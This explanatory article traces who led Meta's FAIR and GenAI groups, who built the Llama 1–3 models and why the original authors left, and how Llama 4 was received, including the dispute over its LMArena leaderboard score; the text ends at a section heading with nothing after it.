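# Who led Meta's Llama models and AI research before Superintelligence Labs

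## Who ran Meta's research laboratory, and what did they control?

Until the middle of 2025, Meta divided its AI work between a research laboratory and a product group. The laboratory, FAIR, began in 2013 as Facebook AI Research and was later renamed Fundamental AI Research. Yann LeCun was its first director, and Joelle Pineau headed it from 2023 to 2025. The product group, GenAI, was formed in February 2023 and worked on generative AI, systems that produce text or images, under Ahmad Al-Dahle. Both groups worked on Llama, Meta's family of AI models, at different times. LeCun never ran GenAI, and he had stopped managing FAIR five years before the first Llama came out, though readers may assume he led Llama because he was by far the company's most famous scientist.

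The Llama models are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write and code. In pretraining, the first and most costly stage of building one, the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training later turns it into a useful assistant. Meta released the Llama models with open weights, which means it published the trained parameters, the numbers a model computes with, so that others could run and modify the model. Press reports usually call this "open source".

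### LeCun hands over the management

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, founded FAIR with LeCun in December 2013. According to *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025), the lab's stated mission was to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all". LeCun had taught at New York University since 2003 and kept his chair there. He had become known at Bell Labs for convolutional neural networks, a design for recognising images that banks adopted to read cheques. According to *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025), machines using his system at one point processed 10 to 20 percent of all cheques in the United States. FAIR started with offices in Menlo Park, London and Manhattan, opened in Paris in 2015, and later added smaller laboratories, including one in Montreal.

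In January 2018 LeCun stepped down as FAIR's director and became chief AI scientist. Facebook, as the company was then called, hired Jérôme Pesenti, who had run the start-up BenevolentTech and had earlier been a technical executive at IBM. According to the news site Quartz, which interviewed LeCun at the time, Pesenti took charge of both FAIR and Applied Machine Learning, the group that put AI into products such as the News Feed. He reported to Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer. LeCun reported to Pesenti but kept control of FAIR's research direction, while Pesenti took over its day-to-day operations.

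LeCun said Facebook made the change because both groups reported directly to Schroepfer, who no longer had time for them, and the company needed somebody to "basically oversee all the AI". Bloomberg's *Facebook Names Former IBM Watson Executive as Head of AI Group* pointed to Pesenti's "more managerial background" and suggested that Facebook might want to use more of its research in the business. Both explanations could be true. Nothing suggests that LeCun resisted the change. He took part in the search for Pesenti and told Quartz that he was "quite happy" to hand over the management of more than a hundred researchers. After leaving Meta, he told *MIT Technology Review*, "I kind of hated being a director", in an interview quoted in 1001RSS's *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager*.

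The split of 2018 separated two jobs. A chief scientist sets the direction of research, deciding which problems are worth years of work and which approaches look like dead ends, and argues for that direction in public. The head of a laboratory decides whom to hire, how to spend the budget and which projects get people. A chief scientist can therefore be very influential without being able to start or stop a product. In July 2025, Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the new organisation under Alexandr Wang that was taking in Meta's AI teams, and people wondered what was left for LeCun. LeCun responded that month with a narrow description of his job that didn't mention Llama. In a post reproduced in Briefly's *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*, he called himself "Chief Scientist for FAIR" and said the role had always been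 about long-term research and "building the next AI paradigms".

LeCun had also told Quartz that he would gladly give up the role of AI evangelist for the company, but after the handover he remained its most outspoken scientist. He said publicly that LLMs would never reach human-level reasoning, even as Meta spent heavily on building them.

### Who managed FAIR from 2018 to 2023

No one person can be named as the laboratory's head for these five years. Pesenti was the senior manager until June 2022, but his job covered product work as well as research, and FAIR had its own managers beneath him. One was Antoine Bordes, a machine-learning researcher who had joined Facebook in 2014. A July 2019 interview, CTech's *Companies Must Invest in Research Unrelated to Their Product, Says Facebook Exec* (2019), gives his title as director of AI research. Another was Pineau, whose company profile, Meta's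 *Joelle Pineau*, lists her as "co-managing director" and vice-president for AI research. The profile doesn't name the other managing director, but it was probably Bordes, since Meta named Pineau, Bordes and LeCun together as FAIR's leaders in 2022.

Pineau was a professor at McGill University, working on planning and learning in robots and other systems that can sense only part of their surroundings, when Facebook recruited her in May 2017. McGill announced at the time that she would head Facebook's new AI laboratory in Montreal, one of the company's several research sites. She began directing the whole research division only in 2023, according to the Associated Press report that ran as Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025). Goldman also writes that Pineau had led FAIR "for the past two years", but a photo caption in the same article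 wrongly dates her leadership to 2017, the year she joined Facebook.

Some press reports overstate how long LeCun ran FAIR. The Decoder, covering a reorganisation in June 2022, reported that FAIR would "continue to be headed by" him, with Pineau and Bordes alongside. In November 2025, eWeek's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist to Exit and Launch Startup* described him as having led the laboratory since its founding, which credits him with about seven years of management that other people did. Fortune (2025) correctly gives him five years as founding director and seven as chief AI scientist. The mistake is understandable, because LeCun was the person reporters called.

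### From Reality Labs to the product organisation

FAIR's place in the company changed twice in less than two years. In June 2022 Andrew Bosworth, by then chief technology officer, broke up the central AI organisation that Pesenti had run. In its announcement, Meta (2022) said the central group had made it hard to build AI deeply into products, so the product groups should own their AI systems themselves. The teams working on recommendations, advertising and the protection of users moved to product engineering. FAIR kept its mission and charter but moved to the research arm of Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual- and augmented-reality devices. Pesenti left that month. He had helped design the new structure, as Axios reported in *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022), so his exit was planned.

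After the same reorganisation, Pineau was also to lead a group of AI managers from across the company and evaluate Meta's overall progress in AI. This gave her a company-wide role some months before she became sole head of the laboratory, though it was one of review and coordination, since the product groups now owned the systems her group would be looking at. The move was awkward for FAIR, which worked on language, vision and robotics but now sat inside a hardware division. Goldman reports that many of its researchers left as a result.

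The second change came on 18 January 2024, when Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta was combining FAIR with GenAI. He said that the next generation of services "requires building full general intelligence", and that good assistants needed advances in reasoning, planning, coding and memory. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, also saw the announcement as a recruiting pitch, because many of the best researchers wanted to work on general intelligence and were going to OpenAI and other start-ups to do it. The goal was a reversal for Meta, because Pesenti, while he ran AI at the company, had dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do most of the mental work a person can, as "technobabble".

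After the merger, the research side reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Smith names Cox as LeCun's superior until Wang arrived in mid-2025. A former leader of FAIR described the consolidation to Goldman as a "blow", but "merger" is too strong a word, because FAIR kept its name, its head and its staff. Capital Brief lists FAIR as one of Meta's three main AI teams just before June 2025, alongside an AI products group and an "AGI foundations" team under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. However, a team in GenAI had taken over the Llama models after Llama 2, so Pineau, as head of research, had no authority over Llama 3 or Llama 4.

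This was hard to see from outside the company. Pineau was the public face of Meta's open-source policy. When she resigned, Silicon UK's *Meta AI Head Announces Departure* listed the Llama family among the projects she had helped oversee, without distinguishing the early models from the later ones.

### Pineau's departure

Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she was leaving, in a LinkedIn post quoted by Silicon UK. Her last day would be 30 May, after nearly eight years. She gave general reasons, writing that the world was changing, the race for AI was accelerating and Meta was preparing for "its next chapter", so it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work". She planned to take some time to reflect. Meta thanked her for her leadership of FAIR and called her an important voice for open source. Neither she nor Meta named a successor.

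Meta released Llama 4 a few days later to a poor reception, but no report shows that Pineau was in charge of the model or left because of it. GenAI built it. She told Goldman that "the time was simply right for me personally" and that she remained enthusiastic about Meta's AI strategy. A departing executive would probably say this whatever her reasons, so her statement is weak evidence either way.

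For a few weeks, LeCun again led FAIR, a job he had been glad to give up in 2018, while he, Cox and Pineau looked for a replacement. They found Rob Fergus, a former colleague who had spent six years at Facebook as a research scientist and then five at Google DeepMind as a research director. Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab* reported the appointment before Pineau's last day.

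After leaving Meta, Pineau became chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, in August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*). She still held the post in 2026, according to the University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau*, which describes her work at Cohere as making the company's software more traceable and secure.

### Was the laboratory dying?

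In the week after her resignation, Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees, one of whom said that FAIR had been "dying a slow death". Others who had worked at the laboratory said that Meta had for years been giving less priority to open-ended research and more to generative products, and that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. One researcher who left in 2021 remembered that staff could once take an idea in robotics, vision or speech to their manager and "just do it". Another, who left in 2023, thought Zuckerberg "clearly values GenAI over FAIR at this point".

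The complaint about computing power is the most serious of these, because experiments on large models need many specialised chips, and a laboratory without them cannot compete, however much freedom its researchers have. Meta as a whole had plenty of chips. Kahn cites analysts who estimated that it received 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors in 2023, as many as Microsoft and three times as many as any other customer. If FAIR went short, it was because of how Meta allocated its chips, and the head of FAIR does not seem to have had final authority over that. Meta would neither confirm nor deny the complaint, saying that it does not comment on how it allocates computing power.

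"This is most definitely not the death of FAIR," LeCun wrote to Goldman, calling it "more like a new beginning". He argued that GenAI had taken over the product work, so FAIR could return to what he calls advanced machine intelligence (AMI), his programme for machines that understand the world, reason, plan and learn as efficiently as animals and people do. Pineau said that exploratory research still had strong support at Meta and that FAIR remained a distinct organisation. Meta said that its commitment and plans were unchanged, but it added that FAIR's long-term research would "ultimately allow us to build our best products", which was the emphasis the former employees objected to.

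Some people who had worked at the company did not mind the change. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019 and now runs Lightning AI, called those years a "honeymoon period" and the return to products a "natural evolution". Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team lost their jobs in 2022, thought it would be "great if FAIR disappears" and that companies wanting basic research should give the money to universities. A former FAIR researcher expected the laboratory to survive because exploratory research would come back into fashion after a period of exploiting existing ideas.

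Both sides agree that GenAI had taken over Llama and that Meta was putting products first, but LeCun saw this as freedom for FAIR, while the former employees saw it as neglect. Some of these critics had left two or more years earlier, so their picture of FAIR in 2025 was partly second-hand. The laboratory was also hardly vanishing, having grown from a hundred or so researchers in 2018 to around 1,000 employees. But headcount was never the critics' main point. They have the better case on FAIR's computing power, which Meta declined to answer questions about, and on its standing within the company, where Meta's reorganisations support their view. LeCun's new beginning also depended on Meta's willingness to wait for research that might take a decade to produce results, which he had no authority to guarantee.

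In June 2026 Meta gave Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the safety start-up Virtue AI, the title of vice-president of AI research. Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, reported that her task at MSL was to help shape safety and security. By October Meta was letting go of the people it had hired from Virtue AI, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. A Korean report by 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, includes Song among them.

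## Who built the first three generations of Llama, and why did the original team leave?

A small team at FAIR's Paris office built the first Llama. Llama 2's developers started it at FAIR and finished it in GenAI, Meta's product group, which then built Llama 3. By the time Meta released its largest Llama 3 model, in July 2024, most of the first model's authors had left the company.

### The first Llama

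Meta released Llama on 24 February 2023. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), describes four models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. It names fourteen authors and gives their affiliation only as "Meta AI", but later accounts place them in Paris. LeCun wrote in November 2025 that about a dozen researchers at FAIR-Paris had made the model, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). Thomas Scialom, a Meta researcher who worked on the next two generations, told the Latent Space podcast that "my friends from Paris office" had created it. He added that Hugo Touvron, the paper's first author, and Guillaume Lample, its last, had done their doctorates partly inside Meta.

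The team's main idea was that a smaller model trained for longer can cost less in the end, because a developer trains a model once but pays for computing every time somebody uses it. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had worked out how large a model should be for a given training budget, and they recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens. Their 13-billion version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks, and it could run on a single graphics chip. The largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind, although it trailed them by a few points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. All the training data came from public sources.

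Ross Taylor, a researcher at Meta, did not think the model was a technical advance. He had led the research on Galactica, a language model for science whose public demo Meta withdrew after three days of criticism in November 2022. In an interview with Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he said that Llama "was not state-of-the-art in any sense" and had succeeded by following OpenAI in an open way. That is a little harsh on the paper's results, but the OpenAI model the paper mainly compared Llama with was from 2020, and ChatGPT was already out. Openness certainly mattered. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, somebody leaked them within weeks, and the demand from developers surprised Meta's leaders, as Goldman (2024) reports in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*.

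### A rival inside the laboratory

The Paris team had been competing with colleagues for chips. In 2022 a mostly American team at FAIR released OPT-175B, a language model as large as GPT-3, while the Paris researchers pursued a smaller one. McKay, in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, summarises a September 2023 report by The Information that the Paris team felt it was getting too little computing power compared with the OPT team. The dispute went up the chain of command and continued. In their paper, Touvron and colleagues listed OPT among the open models that could not compete with the best from Google and DeepMind.

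Joelle Pineau confirmed part of this to The Information. She acknowledged "some tension" between the Llama team and others, and said that leaders from different parts of the business divided up the computing power about once a month. So she probably could not have settled the dispute alone.

Antoine Bordes, who McKay says headed FAIR's Paris office, resigned a week before Llama came out. He was exhausted from working California hours, and his departure widened the split between the two sites. Meta eventually settled the argument over which model to build in the Paris team's favor, abandoning OPT and moving people from both teams to Llama 2. Several members of the Paris team had already left by then.

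### The departures

Before Llama 2 came out in July 2023, six of the 14 Llama authors had left or said they were leaving, according to a Wall Street Journal count reported in The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*. That September, The Information reported that more than half had gone. By May 2025, 11 had left, and five of them were at the French start-up Mistral, according to Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*.

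Business Insider took its dates and employers from LinkedIn profiles. The last column of the table shows which of the Llama authors also co-wrote *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) or are listed as core contributors to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Llama 1 author | Left Meta | Employer in May 2025 | Later Llama papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Lample | Early 2023 | Mistral | None |
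| Edouard Grave | February 2023 | Kyutai | None |
| Gautier Izacard | March 2023 | Microsoft AI | None |
| Armand Joulin | May 2023 | Google DeepMind | None |
| Timothée Lacroix | June 2023 | Mistral | None |
| Marie-Anne Lachaux | June 2023 | Mistral | Llama 2 |
| Thibaut Lavril | June 2023 | Mistral | Llama 2 |
| Eric Hambro | November 2023 | Anthropic | None |
| Aurélien Rodriguez | July 2024 | Cohere | Llama 2, Llama 3 |
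| Baptiste Rozière | August 2024 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
| Naman Goyal | February 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | Llama 2, Llama 3 |
| Hugo Touvron | Still there | Meta | Llama 2, Llama 3 |
| Xavier Martinet | Still there | Meta | Llama 2, Llama 3 |
| Faisal Azhar | Still there | Meta | None |

According to these dates, exactly half the authors had left by September 2023, so The Information's count was either slightly high or included someone who had given notice but not yet left. Those who left had spent an average of more than five years at Meta.

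Lample and Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris with Arthur Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind and had not worked on the Llama paper. Lample became chief scientist and Lacroix chief technology officer. The company debuted in June 2023 and released several well-regarded open models, competing with Meta in a field that Lample and Lacroix had helped Meta enter. Fortune (2024) reported in April that Mistral was seeking a valuation of $5 billion, and a year later Goldman put its value at $6 billion.

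The fight over computing power can explain only some of the departures. By the Journal's count, eight of the 19 OPT authors had also left, almost the same proportion as for Llama, even though the Paris researchers thought the OPT team was getting more than its share of computing power. The OPT researchers may have had a different grievance, since Meta dropped their model. Start-ups and rival companies also badly wanted people who had trained a large language model, and Meta was moving hardware from research to products. The three departures of 2024 and 2025 came well after the end of OPT and need some other explanation. The quarrel probably hastened the exits of early 2023, but many of these people would have had attractive offers without it.

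### A product group with its own models

On 27 February 2023, three days after Llama's release, Mark Zuckerberg announced GenAI, which he described as a "top-level product group" that would "turbocharge" Meta's work on generative AI, beginning with creative tools and chat in WhatsApp and Messenger. *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* (Barinka, 2023) reported that the group would bring together dozens of employees from across the company. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that more than 2,000 employees applied to join and that the group soon had hundreds of people.

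Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head, was an engineering executive who had spent 16 years at Apple and joined Meta in April 2020, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*. He had come to work on metaverse products. In the new job he reported directly to Cox, almost a year before FAIR did. Al-Dahle told Goldman that he had "a big remit" to develop state-of-the-art models and put them into products "at record speed". Because his job included models from the start, Meta now had two groups with a claim to build the next Llama.

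Manohar Paluri worked under him. Fortune (2024) described Paluri that December as a vice president of generative AI engineering, and Goldman names him as the leader of the team that took over Llama. The date of that takeover is difficult to establish.

### Who made Llama 2?

In April 2025 Goldman wrote that Pineau and FAIR had developed the original Llama and Llama 2, and that Paluri's team took over afterwards. But according to Blockchain.News, LeCun said in a November 2025 post that GenAI had developed Llama 2, 3 and 4. He also said that he had worked on none of the Llama models, though he had argued for the open release of Llama 2.

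The Llama 2 paper, from July 2023, supports LeCun about which organisation was in charge. All 68 authors are listed under "GenAI, Meta". Pineau is not an author and is thanked in the acknowledgements as an early reviewer, which would be odd if she had been directing the project. But the paper also shows how much the model owed to FAIR. Six of the first Llama's authors signed it, and the acknowledgements name Joulin, Grave, Lample and Lacroix as "members of the original Llama team who helped get this work started", so ten of the original fourteen contributed in some way. Lachaux and Lavril, both listed under GenAI, had left Meta the month before the paper came out.

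Scialom told Latent Space that the work began after he had been on the Galactica team, which was preparing a version that could follow instructions when ChatGPT appeared. Meta's leaders then wanted an equivalent as soon as possible. The developers started from Llama 1 and concentrated on turning it into a chatbot, a job for which there was little published guidance. They did not know whether they would need a hundred thousand human judgements or ten million. Touvron and colleagues eventually collected about 1.4 million comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. Touvron's co-authors included Taylor and Robert Stojnic, who had also come to language models through Galactica.

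People from FAIR started Llama 2, and GenAI, which had absorbed some of them, finished it. An affiliation shows where people worked when a paper came out, which may not be where they did most of the research. Still, GenAI has the better claim to the finished model, because the Llama 2 paper listed GenAI when it came out, while Goldman and LeCun wrote roughly two years later. Goldman's date for the handover is probably several months too late.

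### Llama 3 and the race with GPT-4

Llama 2 was popular but far behind GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It scored 68.9 on MMLU, compared with 86.4 for GPT-4, and 29.9 on the coding test HumanEval, compared with 67.0.

Al-Dahle wanted to close that gap. In October 2023 he wrote to Touvron, "Our goal needs to be GPT-4," and told him that 64,000 graphics chips were coming. "We need to learn how to build frontier and win this race," he added. He also wrote that "Mistral is peanuts for us", although several of Touvron's co-authors worked there by then. A court unsealed the messages in January 2025 in Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright case, and TechCrunch reported them in *Meta execs obsessed over beating OpenAI's GPT-4 internally, court filings reveal* (2025). They are good evidence that Al-Dahle was in charge, since they show him, as head of GenAI, setting the target for the model and promising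 the hardware to one of its developers.

Pineau still had some part in the discussion. Windows Central, drawing on The Verge, describes an email in which Sony Theakanath, a director of product, asked her about using LibGen, a site that distributes pirated books, for internal benchmarks or training. According to the email, GenAI already had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3. This suggests product managers still consulted the head of research about data, but it does not show that she controlled what went into the model.

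The chips mattered because training the models took so much computation. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct it. The largest Llama 1 model had 65.2 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, matching the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. That is about 69 times as much computation, because the model had roughly six times as many parameters and trained on eleven times as much text. The Paris team had needed 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about 21 days to train the largest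 Llama 1 model. At the same speed, those chips would have taken about four years to train the largest Llama 3 model.

Meta released the smaller Llama 3 models in April 2024. According to The Information, the 70-billion-parameter version was the best open model on the leaderboard later known as LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The 405-billion-parameter version followed in July and met Al-Dahle's target for GenAI. It scored 87.3 on MMLU, ahead of the 85.1 of a GPT-4 version from that January. By then, however, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which scored 89.1, and Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 89.9. On the day of the July release, Scialom told Latent Space that Meta had closed the gap with GPT-4 but had not quite caught up with GPT-4o.

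It is only partly clear who led each stage of the work. According to Latent Space, Scialom led post-training for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Soumith Chintala was one of the leads for AI infrastructure at Meta. Chintala's role extended beyond Llama, and the Llama 3 paper lists him as a contributor, meaning he worked on the project for at least a fifth of its duration. Taylor headed a team working on reasoning. The paper does not identify who led pretraining, because it lists more than 200 core contributors alphabetically by first name, without their roles.

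The list is more useful for showing which executives were involved. Al-Dahle and Paluri are both listed as core contributors, which required working on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project. Pineau and LeCun are not on either list of contributors, but the acknowledgements thank them, along with Zuckerberg, Cox and five others, for their "invaluable support".

GenAI also had a separate team gather the pretraining data, with strong incentives to keep benchmark questions out of it, since a model that has already seen the questions will get misleadingly high scores. Only a small group of researchers who had not helped develop the model could run the human evaluations or see the results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls organisational decisions like these "pivotal" to the project's success.

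## What went wrong with Llama 4, and who was held responsible?

GenAI released the first Llama 4 models on Saturday 5 April 2025. Meta had reportedly delayed them several times because they fell short of its technical targets, according to The AI Economy's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025). Meta had used a website's ranking to promote the models, and three days after the release the website's operators publicly objected. That month Mark Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice, and by the end of June he had put a new person in charge of all Meta's AI teams.

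### Two models released, one unfinished

Llama 4 was Meta's first family of models with a "mixture of experts" design. In Llama 3, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It needs the memory of a large model but runs at roughly the cost of a small one. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives these sizes:

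| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Experts | Status on 5 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Still training |

In a launch statement that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, called Scout the "highest performing small model" and said it could take in more than 10 million tokens at once. He said Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks and matched a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on reasoning and coding. According to Al-Dahle, Behemoth was unfinished but outperformed GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several science and mathematics tests. He also said an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena.

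Behemoth was the only one of the three meant to compete with the best models anywhere. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. With 30 trillion tokens, training Maverick would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what the largest Llama 3 model needed. Training Behemoth would have taken about 5 × 10²⁵, somewhat more than that Llama 3 model. Meta also trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's predictions, and the estimate for Maverick leaves out that benefit.

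### The score of 1417

LMArena, then also known as Chatbot Arena, turns its users' votes into scores. Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model the strength that best accounts for all the votes. It had earlier used Elo, the rating system from chess. On the Elo scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their scores, R:

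P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91 percent.

Maverick ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard with a score of 1417, but people who downloaded the model soon reported that it did not perform like the one on the site. On 8 April LMArena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and added the version Meta had released to the public.

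The released Maverick scored about 1273, 144 points below the experimental version, and ranked 32nd by 12 April. That gap implies that voters shown both versions would have preferred the experimental one about 70 percent of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70).

The score was real, and Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version. But Meta cited the score as evidence of Maverick's value for money in the same post that invited developers to download Maverick. LMArena's complaint was fair, because few readers would have guessed that the two models were different. Maverick's rank of 32nd is a poor guide to its quality, because many scores were close together and the site ranked older systems above Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was widely used.

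Presentation accounts for some of the difference. With LMArena's optional adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. Fifth is still far above 32nd, so either the adjustment misses some of what voters liked, such as a friendly tone, or the answers were better in other ways too.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 models on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. The total was 43 including the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Google, the next most active company, had tested ten on the main site. Companies could see how each version scored without publishing the results.

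The objection to this is that even identical models get slightly different scores, because different voters judge them on different questions. A company that tests several versions and publishes only the best score will therefore tend to publish a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the effect, but their paper is inconsistent about its size, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

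LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of this. It said that any company could test as many models as the site had room for, and that the rules had been public since March 2024. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the simulation proved little because its authors had chosen how widely the scores would vary. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

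| Comparison | Gap in points | Expected share of votes for the higher scorer |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena's estimate for 50 private tests | 11 | 52% |
| Two identical models, Singh and colleagues | 17 | 52% |
| Two versions of one model, Singh and colleagues | 38 | 55% |
| Simulation, Singh and colleagues | 50 or 100 | 57% or 64% |
| Experimental and released Maverick | 144 | 70% |

LMArena is right about the simulation. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean, so the gain depends almost entirely on the spread. The identical copies had margins of error of around 20 points, which suggests that the standard deviation is about 10 points and that luck would add about 20, so luck cannot explain a 144-point gap. Meta had made a version that voters preferred, then released a different one.

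Private testing could still have helped Meta discover what voters liked. Willison said LMArena had skipped over the paper's most interesting point, that unpublished tests encourage companies to tune their models for the leaderboard. LMArena had replied that it published scores only for publicly released models, which seems inconsistent with the 1417 score. It later planned to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, a Meta competitor with its own models on the site. They disclosed this, and LMArena did not dispute the count of 27.

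### How good were the released models?

Maverick did fairly well on ordinary tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven benchmarks, behind DeepSeek's V3 at 53 and GPT-4o at 50. Scout got 36. A few days later, Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in a format it had been marking wrong, and Scout rose to 43 and Maverick to 50. Maverick was also cheap to run, at up to a tenth of the price of GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking when Maverick was released.

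Maverick and Scout both did badly on long texts. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether a model can follow what changes in a long narrative and what each character knows. At 120,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 28.1 percent for Maverick and 15.6 percent for Scout. Meta had trained Scout on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to extend that limit to 10 million. Meta had also tested Scout on finding single facts hidden in long documents, which is much easier than following a plot.

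Llama 4 also had no reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. Meta compared Behemoth with "non-reasoning models", which left out some of the strongest competitors in mathematics and coding. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later told the journalist Alex Heath that Llama 4 was a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything", Finviz reported in January 2026. That seems about right for Maverick, which was decent and inexpensive but came from a company that had promised to lead.

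### Two different accusations

Some critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which would have made its scores meaningless. Al-Dahle denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He said the results were uneven because Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready" and the companies hosting them had not yet got them working properly. The rise in Scout's score shows that testing problems could affect results, though in that case the problem was in the marking, not the hosting. No public evidence shows that Meta trained on test questions.

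Yann LeCun made the other accusation as he was leaving Meta. He told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks to raise its scores. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported the interview on 2 January 2026.

LeCun had not run the Llama 4 team. He had recently said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was also starting a company on the premise that such models were a dead end, which gave him a reason to think poorly of the people building them. His account fits the LMArena episode, where Meta used a special version for one benchmark, but his published remarks name no other benchmark, so they add little to what was already known about the testing.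 LeCun also thought the product teams had fallen behind because they ignored researchers' new ideas in favour of approaches that were "safe and proven".

Zuckerberg had given his own explanation within weeks of the release, in an interview that Willison (2025) quoted on 1 May. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top" of LMArena. The released version had "no tuning for that at all", so it ranked lower. He thought many benchmarks were easy to game, and said optimising for them too much had "led us astray" from what people wanted in Meta's products. The tuning explains why the two versions scored so differently, but not why Meta had advertised the higher score.

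In *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, the interviewer, Patel, asked whether any benchmark could show objectively that Llama was better than its rivals. Zuckerberg replied, "Our benchmark is basically user value in Meta AI," the company's assistant. Patel pointed out that nobody could use that to compare Llama with other companies' models. Zuckerberg also said that he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 releases and that Behemoth was "coming up". Meta had needed to build new infrastructure just to post-train Behemoth, he said, and was still working out how developers could use such a large model.

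Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025 but did not release it that year. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) covered the company's next model in April 2026.

### Zuckerberg looks for a new team

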